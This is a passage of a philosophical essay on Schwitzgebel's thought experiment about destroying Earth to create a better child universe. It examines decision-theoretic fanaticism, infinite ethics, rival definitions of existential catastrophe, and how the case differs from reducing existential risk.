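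How bad it is to be timid depends on how one does it. One way is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches the limit. A billion times as many lives would then be worth less than a billion times as much, which could be enough to make the one-in-a-million switch a bad bet. But how close we are to the limit depends on things that we can't affect. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, if a lot of great things happened in remote galaxies long ago, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. Wilkinson similarly objects that we might need to study how the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding what to do today. Our physicist would have to know how many happy civilisations there already are in other universes.

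Wilkinson also argues that a timid theory usually gives different answers to choices with the same structure. A person who puts a limit on value may refuse to give up the Earth's future for a one-in-a-million chance of any universe, however good, but agree to give up something small for a one-in-a-million chance of something much larger. This can happen even when the small choice is the same as the large one with every value divided by the same number. He thinks it is absurd for the answer to change, and shows that a theory can avoid this, but only if it is extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

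A second way is to be averse to risk. Expected value theory weights each outcome by its probability. Lara Buchak's theory also applies a function r to the probability, which represents a person's attitude to risk. A chance p of a prize, and otherwise nothing, is then worth r(p) times the value of the prize. If r(p) is p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, so flipping the switch is worth only 0.001X and the physicist shouldn't do it. But the physicist should flip it if the chance were better than about one in 32,000, or if the chance were still one in a million but the new universe were worth more than a trillion times the Earth's future. Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak's theory still leads to recklessness unless there is an upper limit on the value of prizes.

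Some people would prefer to ignore very small probabilities. If the physicist ignores anything less likely than one in 100,000, the one-in-a-million switch is worth nothing. But if the chance were 11 in a million, the physicist would multiply it by the payoff again, get 11,000X and destroy the Earth. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on such a small difference in probability. The rule could also tell us to ignore everything, because every possible future is extremely unlikely if we describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, but it still has a sharp threshold.

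None of these helps much if the switch is certain to work. A limit on value makes a new universe less valuable than a billion Earths, but still more valuable than one. Rules about small probabilities don't apply. Risk aversion strengthens the case for destroying Earth, because the uncertain option is now to keep it, and its future may or may not be good. Schwitzgebel makes a related point about longtermism in general. He argues that the distant future is so uncertain that strict risk aversion would seem to justify sacrificing it for safer benefits today.

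A person could reject even the certain trade by discounting the future, but only if they counted the good in the new universe at less than a billionth of its full value. A discount of 1% a year reduces value that much in about 2,100 years, and life in a new universe would presumably take billions of years to develop. But the same discount also makes almost all of humanity's long-term future worthless. As Schwitzgebel says, this reply is available to consequentialists who aren't longtermists, but hardly to longtermists.

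### A position in between

We may not be able to satisfy all of our anti-fanatical intuitions. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that they conflict with three very plausible principles. The first rules out cycles, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The second, a weak principle, is that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. The third is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Tarsney thinks people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, so that a person may have no overall preference between a certain good and a tiny chance of a much greater one.

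*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops an alternative to expected value based on stochastic dominance. On this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Keeping the Earth gives the physicist a much better chance of a moderately good result, while flipping the switch gives a better chance of an enormously good one. Neither option dominates the other, so the physicist may do either. But if we include our uncertainty about how much good there is in the rest of reality, and that uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value often becomes dominant, though perhaps not when the probabilities are extremely small.

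This kind of theory permits the physicist to refuse, which is welcome, but it doesn't imply that killing everyone for a one-in-a-million chance would be wrong. Many people think it would be, and they would need to find their reason outside decision theory.

Being unsure which theory is correct doesn't avoid the problem either. Some philosophers think we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, weighting each theory by how likely we think it is. Beckstead and Thomas show that on this approach, anyone who gives even a small chance to a reckless theory has to act recklessly, because the potential gains under that theory are so large that they outweigh everything else. They regard this as a problem for the approach as much as a reason to be reckless.

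### Double or nothing

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this problem to Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried had agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Bentham, and that such a person should be neutral about risks to total welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

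Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would be in universes that don't interact. In the same universe, he said, a second Earth might not double the value, because people from the first might have colonised that planet eventually anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the game worked as described, but he set these worries aside and accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen asked whether this would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

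Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 22% higher than at the start. The chance that anything survives all ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%, and if anything does, there are 1,024 Earths. Expected value never favours stopping, but someone who never stops is certain to lose everything.

The black hole case satisfies Bankman-Fried's condition, because our descendants could never have settled a child universe. On Schwitzgebel's original numbers, it is also a much better bet than Cowen's game. After 21 rounds of the game, the chance of survival is below one in a million, as it is with the switch, but the expected value has grown by only about 52%, whereas the switch multiplies it by a thousand. So a person who would play 21 rounds of Cowen's game has no reason based on expected value to refuse the switch.

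Someone with the attitude to risk described earlier, where r(p) is p², would refuse even one round of Cowen's game, since 0.51² × 2 is only 0.52. The same person would destroy the Earth for a one-in-10,000 chance of Schwitzgebel's universe. So someone cautious enough to refuse a nearly even bet can still accept a very unlikely one if the prize is large enough.

Cowen's question refers to the St Petersburg paradox, which shows what is wrong with unlimited prizes even for someone who isn't afraid of risk. The paradox involves a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. But every possible prize is finite, so whatever you won, you would rather swap it for another go. The gamble is better than every one of its possible results, which seems impossible. Beckstead and Thomas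 show that reckless theories have this problem even if they don't use expected value. Such theories must violate either the principle that an option is better if it beats every possible outcome of its rival, or the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good if it always turns out at least as well.

### If reality is already infinite

Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where his utilitarianism might break down, and Bankman-Fried mentioned infinity. He said the calculations work nicely while the numbers are finite, but nobody who has thought about infinite value seems happy with their conclusions. Cowen said that Derek Parfit had once told him the same thing.

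The difficulty is practical because reality may well be infinite. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that modern cosmology makes it quite possible that there are infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If so, the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, and adding or subtracting a finite amount changes neither. This looks like a way to resist the black hole argument, because one more universe would add nothing to the infinite value that already exists.

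But losing the Earth would not reduce an infinite total either. Infinity plus V minus X is still infinity, so flipping the switch, doing nothing and saving a drowning child would all leave the total unchanged. Schwitzgebel considers this reply and says it is more of a problem for consequentialism and longtermism than a solution.

In his later paper, Schwitzgebel turns the problem into what he calls the Infinite Washout Argument. Raising your hand slightly changes the paths of particles, which change the paths of others, and so on. He thinks that, on the most straightforward reading of current physics, the universe will last forever, and chance fluctuations or new periods of inflation will eventually produce new galaxies. If so, raising your hand will have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. The same is true of giving a million dollars to charity and of using the money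 to burn down your neighbour's house. If the charity does an amount of good m and the fire an amount n, the totals are m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞. Neither is defined, so we can't say which is larger.

Even if we give this cosmology a probability of only 0.1%, the expected value of the donation is 0.999m + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined. Bostrom similarly finds that an option with any chance of infinite good and any chance of infinite bad is not comparable with any other option. *Exceeding Expectations* lists this result among the problems for expected value.

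Giving to charity is clearly better than burning down a house, so the argument is best understood as a reason to change how we calculate. Philosophers have proposed several methods for ranking infinite worlds, and the switch ranks very differently depending on the method.

One method is to compare worlds person by person. One world is better than another if everyone is at least as well off in it and somebody is better off. This explains why we should save a drowning child, but it doesn't apply to the switch, which benefits some people and destroys others.

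A more powerful method is to ignore everything that is the same in both worlds and add up the differences. If the switch makes only a finite difference, the result is V − X, as in the original argument. The method that makes ordinary morality possible in an infinite world then also implies that the physicist should destroy the Earth. Schwitzgebel would reply that the effects of any action continue forever, so the differences never end and their sum never converges.

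Another idea is to draw a region around us and compare outcomes by the total value inside it as it grows. Schwitzgebel cites Frank Arntzenius's objection that a method of this sort ranks a world where everyone stays at home above one where equally happy people accelerate away from each other. The method also has a problem with child universes, because a region growing outwards from the Earth would never reach a universe that has lost contact with ours. Unless we add a rule for combining separate universes, the new one adds nothing to the total and the switch is a pure loss. Many people want this conclusion, but their reasons have nothing to do with whether the region can reach the new universe.

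In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if reality is large enough, every person who could exist does exist somewhere. Creating someone here then doesn't give them an existence they would otherwise lack, and killing people to replace them with happier ones only shortens the lives of those killed. He concludes that people who already exist in our region have a much stronger claim on us. On this view, the physicist would not be giving anyone a chance to live. Yudkowsky admits that he is confused about the underlying questions, and a commenter asked how anything we do could matter if every possible life happens anyway. Yudkowsky's answer is that we can still affect what proportion of lives go well. A new universe with a higher proportion of good lives than the rest of reality might improve this slightly, so his argument makes the switch much less attractive without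 quite ruling it out.

The physicist might also create something of infinite value. Suppose that each universe leads, on average, to m more, either because its inhabitants make them or because black holes do. Starting one universe then leads to 1 + m + m² + … universes, which comes to five if m is 0.8 and has no limit if m is 1 or more. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person who believes in this possibility will prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. With slightly stronger assumptions, such a person will always choose the larger chance of an infinite good, whatever finite good is lost. A physicist who reasoned this way would only compare the switch's chance of starting an endless series of universes with our descendants' chance, and the eight billion people on Earth would matter only as possible ancestors of someone who might start one.

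Beckstead and Thomas think this obsession with infinite value might make little difference in practice. They suggest, following Bostrom, that the best way to pursue infinite value may be to help our descendants survive and flourish, since it is unclear how else we could realistically promote it. A working switch would provide another way, but would require killing all of those descendants.

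## Would the act be an existential catastrophe?

Flipping the switch would kill everyone alive and prevent all of their descendants from existing, but whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey later published in *The Monist*, compares definitions in terms of extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. The choice of definition makes no difference for most of the disasters that people actually worry about. It matters in the black hole case because that case combines complete extinction with an enormous gain.

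Suppose for now that the switch is certain to work and that the new universe is good. As before, X is the value of the Earth's future, and V, the value of the new universe, is a billion X.

### Extinction

Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk is the most widely cited. His 2013 version covers any risk that could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently damage that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) still defines the term this way. The switch clearly meets the first condition, since it ends all intelligent life from Earth long before the planet would have become uninhabitable. That condition doesn't mention value, so the act counts as an existential catastrophe however good the new universe is.

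The life in the new universe would originate on its own planets, even if the universe itself originates from the Earth, which the physicist sacrifices to make it. Bostrom discusses a similar case in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He says that if we died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, its fate would not strictly be part of the future of humanity. If a species related to us and living on our own planet wouldn't be part of humanity's future, life in another universe surely wouldn't be either.

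A better reply uses Bostrom's original definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which refers to an "adverse outcome" that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically limit its potential. An outcome that contains a billion times as much good is arguably not adverse. Bostrom also says he refers to intelligent life instead of *Homo sapiens* because the biological species doesn't correspond to what we have reason to value. This suggests he mentions extinction because it normally destroys a great deal of value. The act is still a catastrophe under the wording of his later definition, but his reasons for that wording apply less well to this case.

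The same tension appears in Greaves's paper. She begins by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species and finds two problems. Humanity will inevitably die out one day, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. And even premature extinction need not be one if other intelligent, sentient beings replace us, whether we create them or they evolve by themselves. She also thinks physical location has no moral importance in itself, so it wouldn't matter if our successors lived on other planets. Her best definition of this kind is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She adds that our extinction would still be a catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation existed.

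The inhabitants of a child universe are like these aliens in that they have no ancestors on Earth and don't take over anything we leave behind. But they are more like replacements in that they exist only because the physicist sacrificed us to create them, whereas the aliens would exist whatever happened to us.

Greaves's wording groups the new world's beings with the aliens, since they aren't Earth-originating life, but her reasons support treating them differently. In a footnote, she says it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. Even if an AI with no feelings replaced us, she says, this need not be a catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create many such beings. If those beings can make up for our extinction, it is hard to see why beings created by an unfeeling physical process could not.

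In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's paper of the same title, Grilo (2024) goes further and argues that human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve afterwards. He assumes that the Earth has a billion habitable years left and that such a species would take 132 million years on average to evolve, a rough guess based on the time since the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The chance that none evolves in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

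The switch destroys the planet, so nobody could evolve here to replace us. But Grilo's argument makes the child universe harder to ignore. He thinks strangers who appear on Earth 132 million years from now would make the loss temporary. If location doesn't matter in itself, strangers who appear in a universe we made should also make it temporary, even if they take longer to arrive. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to side with Bostrom about the later species on Earth too.

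### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. This definition doesn't mention extinction. They contrast it with Bostrom's definition using the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe, because the loss of potential may not turn out to be permanent.

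Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future.

If all value counts, wherever it is, flipping the switch is an existential eucatastrophe, because it replaces X with a billion X. This is rather like life originating again on an enormous number of planets. We could avoid this conclusion by taking "the world" to mean our own universe, in which case the act loses X and gains nothing. But people who think location doesn't matter in itself would need some other reason to count only the value in our universe.

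Once the physicist starts the irreversible process, the new universe is as certain as the destruction of the Earth, so expected value rises without first falling. The act therefore does not seem to involve two events, a catastrophe when the Earth is destroyed and a eucatastrophe when the new universe begins. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do describe the totalitarian regime in this way if humanity eventually escapes from it, but their example includes a long period when escape looks unlikely and expected value is low.

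### Gross or net?

Greaves thinks Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition needs a few more words. On her version, an event must largely destroy the expected value *of the future of humanity* to count as an existential catastrophe. She measures this value by how much would be lost if humanity immediately but painlessly went extinct. She adds the words to exclude things like the happiness of aliens we never meet.

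They can also be read as excluding the child universe. On this gross reading, we count only what humanity loses, which is everything, just as a man whose house burns down has lost a house even if he inherits a bigger one the same day. On a net reading, we subtract from that loss the value of whatever the same act creates.

Greaves's formula gives the net answer. An event is an existential catastrophe if

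(expected value now − expected value if the event happens) > α × (expected value now − expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct),

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Let A be the value of everything that the switch doesn't affect, including any aliens, and suppose for the moment that nobody expects the physicist to flip it. Expected value is now A + X. It would be A after an ordinary extinction and A + V after the switch. The condition is then

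(A + X) − (A + V) > α × ((A + X) − A), or X − V > αX.

The left side is roughly minus a billion X and the right side is positive, so the act is not an existential catastrophe. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the new universe were worth less than a tenth of the Earth's future, or less than half if α is 50%.

The calculation also shows why aliens and a child universe differ. Aliens exist in every outcome, so they are part of A, which cancels out. The child universe exists in only one of the outcomes, so it doesn't cancel.

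Greaves's preferred definition in words is less clear. It refers to the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", which seems to mean the gross loss, before subtracting any gains. She also says that we are interested in the absolute loss of value, not in the proportion lost "in some grand cosmic sense". And people usually call something a catastrophe because of what it destroys, so a famine that led to excellent political reforms would still be a catastrophe.

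The net reading still fits the rest of her paper better. She says that the value of humanity's future includes our effects on other beings, and leaves out only value that has nothing to do with whether humanity continues. The value of the child universe does depend on whether humanity continues, because that universe exists only if humanity doesn't. Her treatment of replacement also supports the net reading. An AI with no feelings could prevent our extinction from being a catastrophe only if the good lives it created made up for the ones we lost.

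She also considers the view that only what happens within an event can make it a catastrophe, so the deaths on Earth would count but the universe that followed wouldn't. She rejects this view because most of what is bad about extinction is the loss of a long future. If distant losses can make an event a catastrophe, it would be odd if distant gains couldn't prevent it from being one.

The word "permanent" doesn't support the gross reading. Greaves considers adding it to the definition because of a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it isn't the kind of lasting damage that concerns people who study existential risk. Requiring permanence therefore narrows the definition to some of the events that cause a large loss, so an act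 that causes no overall loss still wouldn't qualify.

### Expected or actual losses

Whether we count expected or actual losses has made no difference so far, because the switch is certain to work. It matters in Schwitzgebel's other version, where the chance of success is one in a million. The expected gain is still 1,000X, so on the net version of Greaves's definition the act is not an existential catastrophe and even counts as a eucatastrophe, although the new universe will almost certainly never appear. A definition in terms of actual value gives the more natural answer that the act would be a catastrophe unless it succeeded.

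Greaves considers the actual-value definition reasonable but sees a difficulty. Helping someone cross the road could change which people are later born, and one of them might become a permanent dictator. Helping would then be an existential catastrophe, which she finds arguably a little strange. The expected-value definition avoids this because nobody could have predicted the dictator, but it gives a different strange result in the case of the one-in-a-million switch.

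An expected-value definition also needs to specify whose probabilities count, and when. It can't depend on people changing their minds after the event, since the switch would leave no people. Greaves instead starts with the probabilities the evidence supports beforehand and asks how they change if we suppose that the event happens.

We can do this by conditioning, which treats the event as news, or by counterfactual imaging, which considers only what the event would cause. Suppose you weren't sure whether the switch worked and then heard that a leading physicist had flipped it. This would be some evidence that it worked, because the physicist presumably had good reasons, but flipping a switch doesn't make the theory behind it true. Greaves prefers imaging, which leaves out this kind of evidence.

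### When refusing is the catastrophe

On the expected-value definitions, leaving the Earth alone can also be an existential catastrophe. The calculation above assumed that nobody expected the physicist to flip the switch. If there was a chance s that the physicist would flip it, the expected value beforehand was sV + (1 − s)X, which is about 100 million X if s is 10%. When the physicist decides to spare the Earth, the expected value falls to X, so nearly all of it is lost.

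Refusing can be an existential catastrophe even if the chance of flipping is very small. If s is one in a million, the expected value beforehand is about 1,001X, and refusing loses 99.9% of it. If α is 90%, refusing is an existential catastrophe whenever s is above about nine in a billion.

According to Greaves, if one possibility is far better than its alternative, the alternative is far better than extinction, and neither is close to certain, then the better possibility tends to count as a eucatastrophe and the worse one as a catastrophe. This makes sense when the better possibility is that humanity avoids a dictatorship. But in the black hole case, it implies that a physicist causes an existential catastrophe by not killing anyone.

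The problem remains even if we say that refusing isn't an event and so isn't a catastrophe. Greaves thinks it is natural, though not compulsory, to say that humanity's never settling space isn't an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly say that if life fails to arise on a planet, it is clearer to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. But Schwitzgebel's project shuts down tomorrow, and a shutdown is an event. Greaves allows that an event can be a catastrophe if it makes some great success much less likely, and the shutdown would do that.

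A committed utilitarian could accept the result, because on that view an enormous amount of good has been lost. Most other people have reason to doubt that every large fall in expected value should be called a "catastrophe".

### Humanity's potential

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It doesn't mention extinction separately because humanity's potential is lost if humanity dies out. Flipping the switch would ordinarily be a clear case, but it is less clear if a universe we create is part of our potential.

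Ord's explanation of his terms gives some support to this idea. He says his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of animals, successors to *Homo sapiens* or "creatures elsewhere in the cosmos". Our potential is what humanity can achieve through everyone's actions, and the value of those actions depends partly on how they affect non-humans. Creating a universe full of life would be by far humanity's greatest achievement. On this reading, the physicist doesn't destroy humanity's potential but uses all of it in a single act.

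Ord also says that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", "humanity" should include them. Taken literally, this would mean that humanity survives the switch, since the physicist gives rise to countless moral agents. Ord probably has closer successors in mind. He focuses on humanity because we are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and if we fail, the capacity to push towards what is best will vanish from the world. That capacity would presumably appear again in the new universe, but its people would have no connection to us.

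*‘Humanity’*, an essay on what humanity is and what its extinction would mean, observes that Ord sometimes writes as though humanity were something greater than the people in it. On this view, humanity would remain the same thing even if different people replaced everyone alive, and cooperation between people would be part of what it is. A completely different set of people is alive every century or so, but each generation teaches the next, whereas nobody could teach the people of a child universe anything. If humanity is a shared project of this kind, the act would end it, and the people of the new universe would benefit from humanity without belonging to it.

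The comparison with savings still works even if they don't belong to it, but whether the savings are well spent depends on what else the money could have bought. Greaves distinguishes three meanings of "potential", and the answer differs for each.

First, our potential might be the value of the best future that remains possible. Flipping the switch leads to a future that was already possible, so it can't increase our potential in this sense and can never be a eucatastrophe. It could easily reduce our potential. In the best future that Schwitzgebel's case leaves possible, however unlikely, our descendants fill this universe and also make many others without destroying the Earth. Flipping the switch would rule out that future, so it would be a catastrophe even if it greatly increased expected value.

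Greaves rejects this meaning. She points out that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom for atom. Under this meaning, a nearly inescapable dictatorship would also leave our potential unchanged, because the best future would still be possible.

Second, our potential might be what we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. If flipping the switch is the best thing we can do, then V is already part of our potential, and the physicist realises it by flipping the switch and destroys it by refusing. But if a wise humanity would have a good chance of filling this universe and safely making others, then flipping the switch destroys that larger potential. Greaves rejects this meaning too, because we shouldn't assume that humanity will act well. Many existential catastrophes, such as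 a permanent dictatorship, are bad precisely because humanity won't act well after them.

The third meaning, which she prefers, is expected value. This brings us back to her formula and to whether we should count gains as well as losses.

In a commentary on Ord's definitions, the research group Convergence Analysis defines an existential catastrophe more fully, as the destruction of the potential of humanity or its descendants to cause morally valuable outcomes. The group rejects a simpler definition in terms of all the potential for value in the universe, because other moral agents might create value without us. It accepts that, under its own definition, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all.

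### What the labels can settle

The table gives each verdict for a switch that is certain to create a good universe, when nobody expected the physicist to flip it.

| Definition | Verdict on flipping the switch |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: premature extinction | Catastrophe |
| Greaves: premature extinction | Catastrophe on the wording, doubtful on the reasons |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: expected value, counting everything | Eucatastrophe |
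| Greaves: expected value of humanity's future, net | Eucatastrophe |
| Greaves: expected value of humanity's future, gross | Catastrophe |
| Ord: potential, if the new universe isn't part of it | Catastrophe |
| Ord: potential, if the new universe is part of it | Depends on what humanity could otherwise have achieved |

Calling the act a eucatastrophe can't show that it is right. The label only means that V is much larger than X, which Schwitzgebel stipulated. We could conclude from this that the physicist should flip the switch only if we assumed consequentialism, which the case is meant to test. Someone who thinks killing eight billion people is always wrong can call the act a eucatastrophe without contradiction.

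Calling the act a catastrophe because everyone dies doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides agree that everyone dies. They disagree about whether the outcome is worse overall, which depends on whether new lives can make up for the ones lost.

The choice of definition can cause mistakes when people use the label in a calculation. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) measures the value of an action by multiplying the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The method assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, which is reasonable when they leave nothing of value behind. If we call the switch a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, the chance of avoiding one is zero, so flipping it gets a value of zero and the calculation leaves out the value of the new universe. If we use the net definition, the chance is one and flipping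 it gets the full value V, even though the facts are the same.

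## How does the choice differ from reducing existential risk?

The usual argument for reducing existential risk and the argument for flipping the switch both start from the idea that the future could contain vastly more good than the present. Yet most people who accept the first argument would be horrified by the physicist's choice. The two choices differ in several ways, and it matters which of these differences would still hold in a case as artificial as Schwitzgebel's.

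### Delay and danger

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins with what we lose by delaying space settlement. Stars are burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. We therefore lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delay settling it. If computers could run human minds, we would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

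Although this seems to imply that utilitarians should develop technology as fast as possible, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could provide, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he considers a reduction of one percentage point in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years.

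The number of future lives at stake is large even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the planet stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives.

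Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this reduction is much larger than it sounds. Humanity must survive ten million centuries in a row to last the whole billion years. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher, and we have little influence over the risk in distant centuries.

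*High risk, low reward* makes a related point with a simple model. If each century is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is only 4v when r is 20%. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, whatever r is, so removing all of it is worth only as much as one extra century. Faster growth in value raises this figure somewhat. But if the risk is high now, the figure is astronomical only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, and the paper finds little support for that assumption.

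These objections weaken the case for prevention much more than the case for the trade. Suppose the new universe would contain a billion civilisations that face the same risks as ours. Their futures shrink in the same proportion as our own, so together they are still worth a billion times as much as ours. Prevention makes one civilisation's future more likely, so its value depends on how long that future would last, while the value of the trade depends on how many futures replace ours.

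### A rule of thumb

Bostrom advises maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, a rule he calls maxipok. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, presents maxipok as an aid to setting priorities when we act out of concern for humanity as a whole. It calls the rule "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It also calls prevention a dominant moral priority, on certain widely held assumptions, when pursued "by means of deontologically permissible methods", meaning without breaking moral constraints such as the rule against killing.

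On Bostrom's definition, flipping the switch makes an existential catastrophe certain, so maxipok implies that the physicist should not flip it. But this gives a utilitarian little reason to leave it alone. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gives the utilitarian principle as "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" and says that it "can be simplified" to "Minimize existential risk!" The simplification works because avoiding catastrophe is normally the best way to maximize utility. When it isn't, a utilitarian has no reason to follow the simplified rule instead of the original principle.

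Reducing existential risk can lower the expected value of the future, even in cases that involve no exotic physics. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. The expected value of the future is 95% of what it could be with the government and 99% without it. Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, still favours the government.

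Bostrom has said the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. The switch adds a future that is the worst possible for humanity but, by Schwitzgebel's stipulation, far better overall than any ordinary future. Maxipok depends on the assumption that no such future is available, so it gives no independent reason to refuse to use the switch.

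### What the living stand to lose

Preventing extinction is good for people alive now as well as for their descendants. Bostrom considers utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist already or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Comparing this with poverty, hunger and disease, he concludes that they should treat preventing extinction as very important but not as their only concern. The stakes might be higher if medicine advances quickly, because some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%.

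In the physicist's choice, the interests of these two groups conflict. Today's eight billion people would lose about 320 billion years of life in total, along with any chance of much longer lives, and all of the benefits would go to strangers.

Preventing extinction also involves some conflict. People who care mainly about the living have a reason to want new technology soon, since the living will otherwise die of old age, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed. Delaying technology by ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point would be very bad for everyone now alive. Money spent on preventing extinction also can't be spent on malaria nets. But in these cases the living receive less help than they might have had, and many of them are safer as a result, whereas the switch kills them.

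The methods usually differ too. The Future of Humanity Institute suggests mapping large asteroids, or stocking an underground refuge with a decade's supplies and keeping a quarantined population in it. Neither requires anyone to kill, deceive or coerce. Some proposed ways of reducing risk are much less innocent, but someone who accepts strict moral constraints can still do plenty of useful work on existential risk, whereas they have no permissible way to destroy humanity's future to create a better world.

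### Time to find out

A person who tries to prevent extinction can recover from a mistake. If astronomers search for dangerous asteroids and find none, they have lost some money and learned something. If engineers discover a flaw in a refuge, they can rebuild it.

This is part of why Ord says in *The Precipice* that we don't need to be certain before we act. If we invest heavily in protecting humanity and later find that we had little duty to do so, we have wasted resources that could have served other great causes. If we neglect a real duty, the loss is far worse and irreversible.

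His comparison works badly for the physicist, because both of the physicist's possible mistakes are permanent. Wrongly flipping the switch destroys the Earth, and wrongly refusing loses the new universe, probably forever. On Schwitzgebel's numbers, the second loss is a billion times greater, so someone who only asked which mistake would be worse would flip the switch.

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a deeper argument, based on moral uncertainty. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and perhaps nobody can yet imagine the best things that could happen. If so, preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it has great option value. Extinction would destroy that ability, so we should prevent it even though we don't know exactly which future to aim for.

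Ord extends this to people who believe that humanity will do more harm than good. He argues that it would still be very valuable to learn whether they are right, and that our descendants should be better placed to judge because they would understand the world more deeply and have a more mature civilisation. He thinks we should protect humanity at least until we know more.

Waiting could be worth more than twice as much as flipping the switch now. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the new universe would be worth a billion times X, the value of the Earth's future, and a 40% chance that it would be equally bad. Flipping the switch tonight is then worth 200 million X. If people could take a century to find out which it is, and flip the switch only if the universe would be good, waiting would be worth about 600 million X. Even with a 20% chance that humanity died out in the meantime, it would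 be worth about 480 million X.

A century of research could plausibly help. Astronomers could estimate how common life would be in the new universe by searching for it around stars in ours. Biologists could learn more about which animals suffer and how much. Philosophers might make some progress on whether happiness can outweigh suffering, though they have long debated the question without settling it.

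But nearly all the extra value in this calculation comes from being able to flip the switch later. If the project closes tomorrow and nobody can revive it, waiting is worth only X. Option value therefore strongly favors postponing the decision, which the deadline makes impossible, but it gives little reason to reject the trade for good.

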